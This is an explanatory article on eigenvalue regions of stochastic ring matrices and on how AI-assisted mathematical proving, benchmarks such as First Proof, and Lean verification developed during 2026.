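For five states the two ranges are 45 to 72 degrees and 135 to 144 degrees. The upper boundary has four pieces:

1. a straight segment from 1 to 0.309 + 0.951i, a fifth root of 1;
2. a curve inwards to about 0.217 + 0.254i;
3. a straight segment out to −0.809 + 0.588i, the next fifth root of 1;
4. a curve back to 0.

At the inner corner, two different five-state rings have the same eigenvalue. All five states wait with probability 0.567 in one ring, while in the other a single state waits with probability 0.990 and the rest never wait. Longer rings have more of these alternating segments and curves. No ring with four or five states can have 0.1 + 0.3i as an eigenvalue, although five-state rings come close, but a six-state ring can.

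The real eigenvalues depend on whether n is even or odd. For even n they fill the interval from −1 to 1, as with four states. For odd n they fill only the positive part of that interval. If λ is an eigenvalue, subtracting each waiting probability from λ and multiplying the results must give the product of the probabilities of moving on, which is positive. When λ is zero or negative, none of these differences is positive, so the product of an odd number of them cannot be positive.

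### Two simplifications of the first proof

The more general paper also makes parts of the February argument easier to understand. Version D proved that F is strictly convex with a second derivative that still contained a and b. Differentiating the shorter formula F(u) = log(sin M / sin(M − u)) twice gives instead

F″(u) = 1/sin²(M − u).

This is positive. Rays from 1 are convenient because the function F depends on λ only through M, which is constant along a ray, and m only determines the smallest angle allowed.

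The other simplification concerns Ran and Teng's polynomial. For a ring of n states in which only one state can wait, the eigenvalue equation gives that state's waiting probability as (λⁿ − 1)/(λⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which must be a real number. Verbeken and Ginis therefore use the test polynomial

H<sub>n</sub>(λ) = Im[(λⁿ − 1)(λ̄ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)],

where Im is the imaginary part and λ̄ = a − ib. The quotient is real exactly when this is zero, provided that λⁿ⁻¹ is not 1.

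For n = 4, both λ⁴ − 1 and λ³ − 1 contain the factor λ − 1. Taking it out of each leaves

H<sub>4</sub>(λ) = |λ − 1|² Im[(1 + λ + λ² + λ³)(1 + λ̄ + λ̄²)].

In the remaining product, 1 + λ + λ² times its own conjugate is real, so only λ³(1 + λ̄ + λ̄²) contributes to the imaginary part. With r = a² + b², that contribution is b(3a² − b²) + 2abr + br², or b times (r + a)² + 2a² − b². The last expression is G, and so

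H<sub>4</sub>(λ) = b|λ − 1|²G(a, b).

The factor |λ − 1|² is present here from the start, because 1 is an eigenvalue of every ring. In February it appeared only after a long expansion.

With more than four states, the sign of the polynomial alone does not determine whether a point is an eigenvalue. For example, 0.09 + 0.16i is an eigenvalue of some five-state ring, although H<sub>5</sub> is negative there. The point lies beyond the curve of the first branch but well inside the second. Verbeken and Ginis therefore keep a condition on the angles in their test and use the sign only where the sum has a maximum. As a result, they don't need a counterpart to Lemma 4.

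They also give the correct reason for the step that went wrong in Lemma 2. The equal angles stay below M because 2πk is less than nM.

Setting n = 4 gives a second derivation of the four-state region. Verbeken and Ginis describe the general argument as independently developed but "heavily indebted" to the May paper. The second derivation is a useful but limited check on the first proof, since Verbeken worked on both and the two proofs share the central idea.

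### How fast must a reaction cycle run?

Verbeken and Ginis apply the region to chemical cycles in continuous time, where a molecule changes from one form to the next at a certain rate. An eigenvalue −d + iω represents an oscillation that decays at rate d and turns through ω radians per unit of time. They ask how large the fastest rate in the cycle must be to produce such an oscillation.

To use the theorem, they convert the cycle into a ring with discrete steps. Let c be a number at least as large as every rate. A random clock ticks on average c times per unit of time. At each tick, a molecule in a form with rate r moves on with probability r/c and otherwise stays as it is. The eigenvalue −d + iω becomes 1 + (−d + iω)/c. As c decreases, this point moves away from 1 along a ray, so the smallest possible c corresponds to the last point on the ray inside the region.

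One example has three stages and the eigenvalue −1 + 0.5i. Nonreal eigenvalues of a three-state ring must be at least 1 away from −1. For c = 5/6, the converted eigenvalue is −0.2 + 0.6i, which is exactly 1 away from −1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A smaller c would put it too close to −1, so the fastest rate must be at least 5/6. The rates 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 achieve this minimum.

If the molecule may also move backwards, a total exit rate of 2/3 from each form is enough, and this is the minimum. The three eigenvalues, 0 and −1 ± 0.5i, add up to −2, which is minus the sum of the three exit rates. The exit rates therefore add up to 2, so the largest cannot be below 2/3.

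A one-way cycle with three rates of 2/3 has the right decay but turns too fast, at about 0.58 radians per unit of time instead of 0.5. Replacing some forward moves with backward ones slows the turning without changing the exit rates. A forward rate of about 0.62 and a backward rate of about 0.04 give the desired eigenvalue. Without backward moves, one stage must slow down, and the other two must speed up to keep the same decay.

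The general inequalities of Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito do not imply this limit. They allow the eigenvalue at c = 3/4, which is too small for a one-way cycle of three stages. Those inequalities cover many more kinds of network, but the complete region gives the exact answer for this one.

### Back to Karpelevich's boundary

Between July and October, Verbeken and Ginis posted five more papers about eigenvalues of stochastic matrices. Two concern the polynomials in Ito's description of the Karpelevich boundary. Specialists divide these polynomials into Types 0, I, II and III. Steve Kirkland and Helena Šmigoc had constructed a family of stochastic matrices for the Type III polynomials and conjectured that there are no others, apart from those obtained by relabelling the states.

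*The Type III realisation conjecture of Kirkland and Šmigoc* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026) proves this whenever the polynomial's parameter α, which runs from 0 to 1, is not zero. When α is zero, the literal statement is false. The counterexample has five states. Four of them form two pairs, with the states in each pair leading only to each other, and the fifth leads into one of the pairs. Every matrix in the conjectured family has a cycle through all five states, but the counterexample has the required polynomial without such a cycle. For Type II, Kirkland and Šmigoc had classified only the matrices with the fewest positive entries. *Stochastic realisers of non-degenerate full-degree Type II reduced Ito polynomials* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026) describes all the matrices for the cases named in its title.

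The proof of Karpelevich's theorem is the most ambitious of the five. Verbeken and Ginis consider an eigenvalue as far from zero as its angle allows, and a polygon that lands inside itself when multiplied by that eigenvalue. After a long geometric argument about where the corners land, they obtain a product equation similar to the ring's and a fixed total for the angles. The logarithms of the lengths again form a strictly convex sum, and Jensen's inequality limits the distance from zero. In February, the same inequality had given only the edge of the four-state region that was already known.

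The other two papers impose new restrictions on the chain:

- In *The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), only two of the 2q states have any choice about where to go next. The region touches the circle of radius 1 at the same points as the region for unrestricted chains of that size, but it is smaller. With eight states, for example, no nonreal eigenvalue has an angle of less than 45 degrees from the positive real axis.
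- In *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), the middle rows of the matrix repeat one list of probabilities, shifted by one place each time, while the first m and last m rows are free. For 101 states, m = 25 is enough to reach every point of the Karpelevich region. Reproducing every possible complete list of eigenvalues takes m = 50, which leaves only one middle row and so no restriction at all.

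Including the ring paper, the same two researchers produced six papers in about five months. Members of the team had posted two related papers in the first half of 2025. AI may account for part of the increase, but several of the new papers reuse the same methods, which would have made them quicker to write even without AI.

### What the AI statements say

The table compares the statements in six of the team's mathematics papers from 2026.

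| Paper | Models | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Vagenende and colleagues on four-state rings, May | An unnamed language model | Partial assistance in developing the proof |
| Verbeken and Ginis on rings of any length, June, revised September | ChatGPT 5.5 | Proof organization and exposition, typesetting, code for figures |
| | ChatGPT 6 Astra | Rewriting |
| Verbeken and Ginis on Type III, July | None mentioned | No statement |
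| Verbeken and Ginis on Karpelevich's theorem, September | ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Fable 5 | Exploring proof strategies, alternatives and connections |
| | Codex 6.1 | Rewriting, diagrams, computational checks |
| Verbeken and Ginis on two random states, September | ChatGPT 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Brainstorming, organizing, drafting, revision |
| | GPT 6 through Codex | Revision, comparison with the literature, exposition |
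| Verbeken and Ginis on Toeplitz interiors, October | GPT-6 Astra | Developing arguments, closing gaps in proofs |
| | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | Rewriting, figures, code for numerical checks |

In February the team credited ChatGPT-5.2 with the roadmap of the proof, symbolic work, reviews and the final restructuring. Newer models have a smaller part in the statement in the paper on rings of any length, if it is read literally, closer to an editor's than a co-author's. This may be accurate, since Verbeken and Ginis already had the angles and the convex sum, and the main new step was to put the branches in order. But "proof organization" is vague. It could mean arranging finished lemmas or deciding which lemmas the proof needs, which was much of what the February roadmap did. The two papers also had different purposes. The February paper was about the model, so the team had good reason to describe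 the model's work in detail, whereas a mathematics paper needs only a short declaration.

By October, the role credited to AI had grown again. In February, people had done most of the work to close gaps in the proof. Verbeken and Ginis now write that discussions with GPT-6 Astra helped to close them. They also write that discussions with AI tools "led to the idea of using a Toeplitz interior", and in the next sentence that the main mathematical ideas came from the authors. Both can be true if the choice of this family of matrices doesn't count as a main idea, or if the authors had the idea themselves during those discussions, but it is unclear from the statement which applies.

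None of the statements identifies a lemma or step that a model proposed, or reports how many suggestions were wrong or how the researchers found the errors. In the ring paper, Verbeken and Ginis say that they reviewed the mathematical arguments and take responsibility for them, but not whether they used a model in the review. The July paper has no statement, which could mean that they used no AI or only that they did not declare it.

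The February transcripts and drafts were incomplete, but outsiders could use them to check the team's account. The later papers come with no chats or successive drafts, so readers have only the authors' summaries of what the models did.

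## How proving with chatbots changed during 2026

In February the Brussels team asked whether vibe-proving would develop as fast as vibe-coding had. Over the rest of the year, models needed less help to find proofs, and software took over more of the checking. People still had to decide whether a result answered the question, and soon there were more results than they could read.

### Three proofs with less guidance

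Liam Price, the amateur behind the Erdős proof mentioned earlier, is 23 and sometimes gives such problems to ChatGPT to see what happens. One Monday in spring 2026 he entered a question about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in it. The primes have the highest score, about 1.64. Erdős conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest number in the set grows.

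According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price knew nothing of the problem's history. GPT-5.4 Pro applied a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had tried on this problem. Terence Tao said that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted experts, including Jared Duker Lichtman. Lichtman had proved the claim about the primes in 2022 and then got stuck on this one. He called the model's raw text "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Price and Barreto had already solved other Erdős problems with AI, but this solution is the best of the series. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the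 field?*, notes that some of the earlier solutions reused known techniques.

In the summer, OpenAI used its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed in the 1970s. The conjecture was that in any network of dots joined by lines, a set of closed loops can cover every line exactly twice, unless some line is the only link between two parts of the network. A loop that crossed such a line could not get back. In the network formed by the edges of a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces cover every edge twice, because each edge borders two faces.

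OpenAI published its prompt, and Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes it as mostly encouragement. OpenAI told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, ignore that the problem was unsolved, and spend at least eight hours on it before giving up. The proof is short and combines methods people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects more cases like this, because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

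Dan Abramov let the model choose the problem as well. He asked Claude for an open question about surreal numbers, a system invented by John Conway that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Claude picked a 1976 conjecture of Conway's about the system's whole numbers, the omnific integers. With ordinary whole numbers, 10 × 21 equals 6 × 35 because both products contain the factors 2, 5, 3 and 7, grouped differently. The conjecture is that any two equal products of omnific integers split into common factors in this way.

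Before starting, Abramov asked whether the conjecture could be stated concisely in Lean, because otherwise he could not have persuaded anyone to look at a proof. At first he just told the model to solve the problem, and those attempts failed badly. The project took a month of his free time. Lean checked the proof, and a few people who knew both Lean and the field looked at the formal statement and thought it was correct.

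| Case | Who set the target | Who supplied the method | Who checked | Tools and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels team, February | Ran and Teng; the team extended their conjecture to a full theorem | The team pointed to a method from 1946, which ChatGPT adapted | Three of the authors | ChatGPT-5.1 and 5.2 on a consumer subscription; hours not reported |
| Price, spring | Erdős; Price picked the problem | GPT-5.4 Pro | Barreto, then experts including Lichtman and Tao | One prompt on a subscription that an AI researcher had given him |
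| Cycle double cover, summer | Mathematicians in the 1970s; OpenAI picked the problem | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Up to 64 agents, with instructions to spend at least eight hours; cost not reported |
| Abramov, September | Conway; Claude picked the problem | Claude, building on recent papers | Lean for the proof, a few people for the statement | A month of free time and what Abramov calls a "boatload" of tokens |

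People had posed all these problems, and in each case the model received or found a precise statement. The source of the method changed after February. Costs are hard to compare because everyone recorded them differently.

Many mathematicians still work more like the Brussels team. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says that when a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find errors in it and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. He worries most about an unnoticed extra assumption, or a theorem applied where it does not hold, in the middle of a lot of sensible mathematics.

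### First Proof: problems that nobody had published

Announced successes do not show how often a model fails, and published conjectures tend to come with partial results and suggested methods, as Ran and Teng's did. A group of academic mathematicians designed a test, First Proof, to avoid both problems. It uses questions that mathematicians encountered in their own research and have solved but not posted anywhere, so a model cannot look up the answer and nobody suggests an approach.

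In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten such questions in February and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. In their own trials, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think one attempt at each question, and the models struggled with many of them. The group expected that conversation would produce better answers. The Brussels team was already conversing with ChatGPT-5.2, from the same family as GPT-5.2 Pro.

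Outside groups then used AI, with varying amounts of human help, to solve more than half of the questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had contributed.

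For the second round, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human input. They used only questions that several leading models had failed in short trials (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. A third round followed in October, and First Proof (2026) published the results.

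| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Questions solved by at least one system | More than half | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model alone | No formal test | 5 of 10 for $117 | 7 of 10 for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | No formal test | 6 or 7 of 10 for $3,200 | 9 of 10 for $1,888 |

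OpenAI's model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program, uses several chatbots to review and improve an answer. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gave ProofCouncil's June score as six, but First Proof's October comparison implies seven. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Liam Price had joined the ProofCouncil team by October.

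GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 per question. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra among other models, cost about 50 times as much and solved two more questions. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Reviewers rated that system below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then ten months old, so proving with chatbots still depended on a few companies' models.

The June round also suggests how much it helps AI systems to have closely related published work. One question resembled a problem that its contributor had solved in an earlier paper, and three systems answered it by adapting the old proof. Some solutions copied the paper's wording and labels without citing it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved questions tended to be further from the existing literature. The referees also noticed that AI solutions often covered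 routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly.

Even without hints, First Proof's questions are easier than open problems in one respect, because each is known to have a fairly short proof. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom instead selected 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August. They gave each of five models $300 per problem to produce a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

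OpenAI's October release shows the same trend on a larger scale. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. The company counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all the problems tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Attempts on hard open problems still usually failed, but a company could now afford to make thousands of them.

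### Which problems suit a language model

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to work out what such problems have in common. He observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that nearly all of the most famous results from models had been examples or counterexamples. In those cases, the model had found an object with some unusual property instead of proving something about every object of a given kind.

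Gowers doubted that models have a special talent for this. He thought it more likely that their wide knowledge and speed let them try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Some ways of finding an example, such as going through familiar objects or choosing one at random, suit this approach well.

Gowers pictured the search for a proof as a tree in which each branch is an idea to pursue. If the tree is deep and has many branches, even a computer cannot explore all of it. Experienced mathematicians discard most branches early because they sense that these lead nowhere. He called this sense a "nose" and had the impression that ChatGPT did not yet have it to the same degree. When he discussed open problems with the model, it often ended by reducing his question to a narrower one. This seemed promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without any progress.

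This account fits the cases above quite well. The Brussels team ruled out most of the possible paths when it named the method. In Price's problem and the cycle double cover conjecture, people had missed a short path to the answer.

The observation about examples was outdated within months. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release (21 per cent) ended with a counterexample. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean-checked proofs that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this rules out any fast way of computing the permanent of a large matrix. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. A single example could not have proved the theorem, because it covers every possible method.

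It is harder to say whether models have acquired a "nose". A 6 per cent success rate could result from a very broad search with little sense of direction. Gowers also warned that a seemingly deep idea may come from a paper in the training data. He thought models would probably overcome this limitation quite soon, and said that a proof as surprising as the best human ones would convince him.

### Should software have to check AI-written proofs?

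In 2025, Emily Riehl proposed that mathematical text written by an AI system should count as a proof only if a proof assistant has verified it, a standard the Brussels proof would not have met. That November, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion*, debated the idea on the Lean forum, where Riehl described it as a way to defend the literature against "vibe proving". As the mathematician Timothy Chow understood her talk, she feared that models would produce so much plausible but wrong mathematics that referees could not keep up.

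Chow first objected that this was a double standard, because mathematicians do not demand formal verification from each other and the origin of a properly vetted argument should not matter. Riehl replied that she was deliberately asking for more. She argued that a human proof has more evidence behind it than the paper contains, because missing steps can often be supplied and the theorem is often true even if the written proof has a mistake.

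Chow came to think that a double standard, with formalisation required only for AI-written proofs, might be useful. Most mathematicians see little value in proof assistants but dislike AI-written proofs, so they might accept formalisation as a remedy. He still saw practical problems, since many proofs mix human and computer work, and authors have a reason to lie if admitting to AI use means months of formalisation. Jason Rute asked about authors who fully understand a proof that came from a model, which is close to the Brussels case. Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalise only the most intricate part, which in the Brussels proof would have been Lemma 4.

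Formalisation has since become much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents produced a Lean proof of the theorem in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. Formalising the Brussels team's 13 pages would be a small job by comparison, so effort is no longer much of a reason to avoid Lean.

As Kevin Buzzard cautioned in 2025, though, a person still has to check what the formal statement means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a Lean file states Fermat's Last Theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3". In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would notice this at once. Other statements are much harder to read. For example, the definitions behind a recent formal version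 of the classification of finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines.

A Lean file can also be correct but prove less than a reader expects. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. On 4 December the company released six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, but the Lean proof covers only one.

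The Brussels team was also right to worry about faulty kernels. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A second, independent checker also accepted the refutation.

None of this would be much of an obstacle for the theorem about four-state rings. The statement involves only a 4×4 matrix, its eigenvalues and one polynomial, so a person could check the statement's formal version in minutes.

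### Which of the Brussels recommendations still hold

The team's advice to start with a definite target theorem is as good as it was in February, and a precise statement is now also needed for a Lean proof. Its advice to choose a problem with a familiar type of argument holds up less well, because Price supplied no method and by October AI systems were answering First Proof's questions without being given one. A related published proof still seems to make success more likely.

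Turning vague criticism into a list of specific obligations is still useful for proofs in prose, especially if models treat the hardest steps too briefly. The Brussels team manually ran several chats in parallel, whereas ProofCouncil and OpenAI's 64 agents do something similar automatically. The team's rule of adopting only repairs that someone can verify still applies.

Lean rechecks a formal proof whenever a step changes, so authors no longer need old drafts to guard against new mistakes, though they still need them to show who contributed what. Companies have been less open about those contributions than the Brussels team was. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts.

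The recommendation to leave long algebra to software now seems too cautious, because Lean can also check the boundary cases that the Brussels team reserved for people. Three papers without Lean code in the October release contained a sign error and had to be withdrawn. The team had spent much of its time looking for this kind of mistake.

Human verification is still the bottleneck for proofs in prose. In October, GPT-6 Astra answered First Proof's ten questions for $36. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade its answers and those of the other four systems.
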